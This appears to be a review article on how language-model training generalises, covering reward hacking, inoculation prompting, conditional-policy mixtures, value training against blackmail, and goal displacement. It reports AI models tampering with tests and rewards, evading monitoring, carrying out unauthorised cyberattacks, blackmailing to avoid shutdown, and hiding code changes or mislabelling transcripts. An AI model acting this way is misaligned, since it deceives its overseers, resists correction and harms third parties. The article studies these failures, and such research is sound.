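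Reward hacking could start the same process without anyone supplying bad examples, because the model finds the shortcuts itself. Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and concluded that a model that learns shortcuts may also learn a general strategy of figuring out what the evaluator checks and satisfying that instead of doing the task.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. The researchers think it had learned to seek reward within whatever task it was doing.

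If Anthropic's account is right, the cheating spread to many tasks, but only to those where cheating was possible. The result also differs from CoinRun, where the agent's input gave it no information about rewards. A language model's training text describes graders and tests, so the model can learn the goal "satisfy the grader". This doesn't show that ordinary training produces that goal, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws and the account of the model's motives comes from the company itself.

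In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to slow reward hacking. They found that a model's weights change direction much more during training runs that end in reward hacking than during clean ones. Their method therefore restricts each update to directions taken from a clean reference. On mathematical problems, the model took longer to start exploiting shortcuts and kept more of its ability to solve the problems. The method is useful, but it delays reward hacking rather than eliminating it, and developers first need some training that they know is free of cheating.

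### Does cheating count as success?

Written instructions don't always stop a model from cheating on an automatic check. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents often write code that produces the expected test results without solving the problem, or tamper with the tests. Sometimes they do this after being told not to, and even mention the instruction in their written reasoning. One analysis that MIRI cites found an explicit justification in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

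Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate depends on how the testers treat attempts that pass by cheating. In the invented figures below, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each length.

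| Task length | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate without the cheating attempts | Success rate if cheating passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50 | 20 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 35 | 30 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 32 hours | 20 | 30 | 20% | 29% | 50% |

The same 300 attempts give a time horizon of 8, 16 or 32 hours. METR faced this problem in its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate depended on whether it counted cheating as success, and it did not consider its figures robust.

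The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to give the model work should count cheating as failure, since cheating doesn't get the work done. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this count may understate its ability. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated gives an accurate estimate only if, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. It may cheat mainly on the tasks that are hardest for it, in which case leaving them out would overstate its ability.

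### Telling the model that bad behaviour is allowed

Developers can also change what a model learns from bad examples without removing them. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out after training. The examples then fit two rules, "behave badly" and "behave badly when told to". A model that follows instructions already mostly behaves as the second rule describes, so it has less to learn, and its behaviour without the instruction changes less.

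This explanation implies that an instruction should work better if it already produces the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that it usually does. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour before training and how well it inoculated against it was 0.57 for reward hacking, 0.57 and 0.69 in two other settings, and 0.90 for reliance on a misleading feature. The strength of the initial effect therefore accounts for between about a third and four fifths of the variation, depending on the setting. However, three instructions that made the model very flattering were poor at inoculating it against flattery.

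Finding a suitable instruction can be hard. The prompts tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. Good safety training may therefore make a model harder to inoculate.

An inoculated model has still learned the bad behaviour, and prompts other than the training instruction can bring it out. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. They behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some extent.

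*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measures how much bad behaviour returns when prompts resemble those used in training. The researchers invented a token to stand for a kind of quarantine and trained a model on bad behaviour under prompts that contained it. They then tested the model with three similar prompts.

| Setting described in the prompt | Misalignment on tests similar to training | Misalignment on other tests |
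|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Prompts that *denied* the model was in quarantine often brought the bad behaviour back too, though the effect varied a lot in strength between training runs. Developers who use words like "sandbox" and "simulation" for innocent reasons could therefore trigger the behaviour by accident.

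Reading a prompt may not be enough to tell whether it will bring back bad behaviour after inoculated training. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more bad behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state during that training. Similarity between these internal states predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is only a correlation, from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests testing a prompt's effect on the model's internal state as well as examining its text.

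Tagade and colleagues partly remedied this by mixing the model's own descriptions of itself into the bad training data, which reduced misalignment more than inoculation did. Using both methods worked best, and also made bad behaviour return less strongly under prompts similar to the inoculating one. They tested this only on GPT-4.1 with the data about artistic tastes. At the highest setting, the self-descriptions enlarged the training set by half, whereas inoculation adds no examples.

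Inoculation prompting therefore protects the model's default behaviour, as intended. But its safety then depends on another description, the condition under which the model behaves badly, and unexpected cases can also fit that condition.

### Alice, Bob and the questions they answer

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built models whose behaviour depends on such conditions, to see what further training would do to them. They treat a model as a mixture of policies:

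π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and wᵢ is the probability that the model follows policy πᵢ. A policy may respond differently to different kinds of prompt. If training changes only the weights wᵢ, it shifts weight towards the policies that score best on the training prompts, regardless of what they do on other prompts.

Their main experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and school-level multiple-choice questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The researchers wrote example answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The model was trained on 1,500 examples, half from each character, and then answered as each character about half the time.

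The researchers next rewarded correct answers to 480 questions, all with label A. The reward took no account of which name the model used.

| | Before the reward training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering as Alice | About 50% | About 100% |
| Accuracy under label A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy under label B | 40% | 0% |

The model had learned to act as Alice, who refuses to answer under label B. It still had the ability to answer those questions, since they were identical to the ones under label A. Training on label B instead led the model to act as Bob and ruined its performance under label A.

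The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the characters gave wrong answers instead of refusing, when the two sets of questions came from different exams, and when one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

Another version labelled the questions by year. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on the 2026 questions didn't improve its answers for 2027. Regularly retraining a model like this would fix each year's problem only after it had appeared.

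Barzdukas and colleagues also prove a result about ties. In their simplified model, each weight is wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ), and training moves the numbers ηᵢ in the direction that raises the average reward R̄ fastest. If policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, then

d/dt log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R̄).

So whichever of the two policies starts with more weight gains on the other until the average reward reaches its maximum. Suppose that one policy behaves well everywhere and starts with a weight of 20%, another behaves well only in training and starts with 30%, and a third fails in training and starts with 50%. The first two always earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the policy that behaves well only in training has risen to 82% and the one that behaves well everywhere has fallen to 17%.

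This makes the model's starting tendencies matter a great deal, as inductive bias did for the coin agent. But Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the characters themselves, and they present the results as proof that such failures are possible, not as an estimate of how common they are. Nobody knows how closely an ordinary model resembles a mixture of fixed policies, though the inoculated models and Anthropic's reward seeker suggest that some models come close in some respects.

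### Do principles carry over better when they come with reasons?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tried to fix this in its own models. They mainly blame Claude 4's safety training, in which nearly all the examples were ordinary conversations, whereas the tests gave the model control of tools such as email.

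The researchers first tried training on examples that closely resembled the tests. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of a model declining similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the model still declined every temptation but more often explained why. The best version of this training cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger version cut it to about 1%.

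A third set of examples looked much less like the tests. In these, a *user* faced a moral dilemma and the model gave advice. This set also brought the rate down to about 1%, using 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The model also did better on a broader set of automated safety tests, which is stronger evidence that what it learned applied in new situations.

An action can fit many rules. For example, a transcript of a model finishing its work and ignoring a chance to blackmail someone fits both "don't coerce people" and "stick to the task in hand". Giving the reason for the action excludes some of these rules. Similarly, a teacher could have saved Fred several experiments by telling him that the berries mattered because they were nourishing.

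But the study doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. In the advice examples, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would keep the actions the same and compare good reasons with irrelevant ones of equal length.

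Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of the good behaviour seemed to depend on the model playing a character called Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This resembles the difference between modelling the trainers' objective and having it as a goal.

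Anthropic says that its models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer blackmail people in these tests. Haiku 4.5's result is weak evidence that good behavior carries over to new situations, because Anthropic had trained that model on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero is stronger evidence, because Anthropic didn't train it on scenarios of this kind.

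All these results come from the company that makes the models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. In Anthropic's newer simulations, which used models from six developers, some agents still altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting for them.

### Keeping to the user's goal

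Independent researchers have tested a more everyday kind of goal, the one a user states in a question. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, give the example of someone who has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A model may reply with pages of comfort and never mention unemployment benefits. Ariel and Laban call this *goal displacement*. Unlike goal misgeneralisation, it doesn't need a distribution shift, because the wording of an ordinary question is enough to cause it.

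One study wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 answers from 18 models. A rater judged each answer by ignoring the purely supportive sentences and checking whether a useful reply remained. In the 130 scenarios designed to tempt models into giving support in place of useful help, models did so between 0% and 37.7% of the time. Models that people rated more highly in a public comparison of chatbots generally did better.

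Preference training seems to help. Ariel and Laban compared successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. In scenarios that combined distress with a hard practical constraint, the model displaced the user's goal in 52.3% of cases after learning from example answers. This fell to 13.8% after direct preference optimisation, a further stage of training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Preference training can also teach models to flatter users, so its effect depends on which answers are marked as better.

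The rates don't measure how often displacement happens in ordinary use, because Ariel and Laban checked in advance that their scenarios could cause it in at least one leading model. They also scored the answers themselves, though two outside raters mostly agreed with them on a sample.

Models also made the opposite mistake, giving unrequested solutions in up to 41.9% of cases where users wanted only comfort. Several models that almost never displaced a practical goal did this often. These models may have learned that a helpful answer contains practical steps, which is a good description of what most users want but fails for someone who only wants sympathy.
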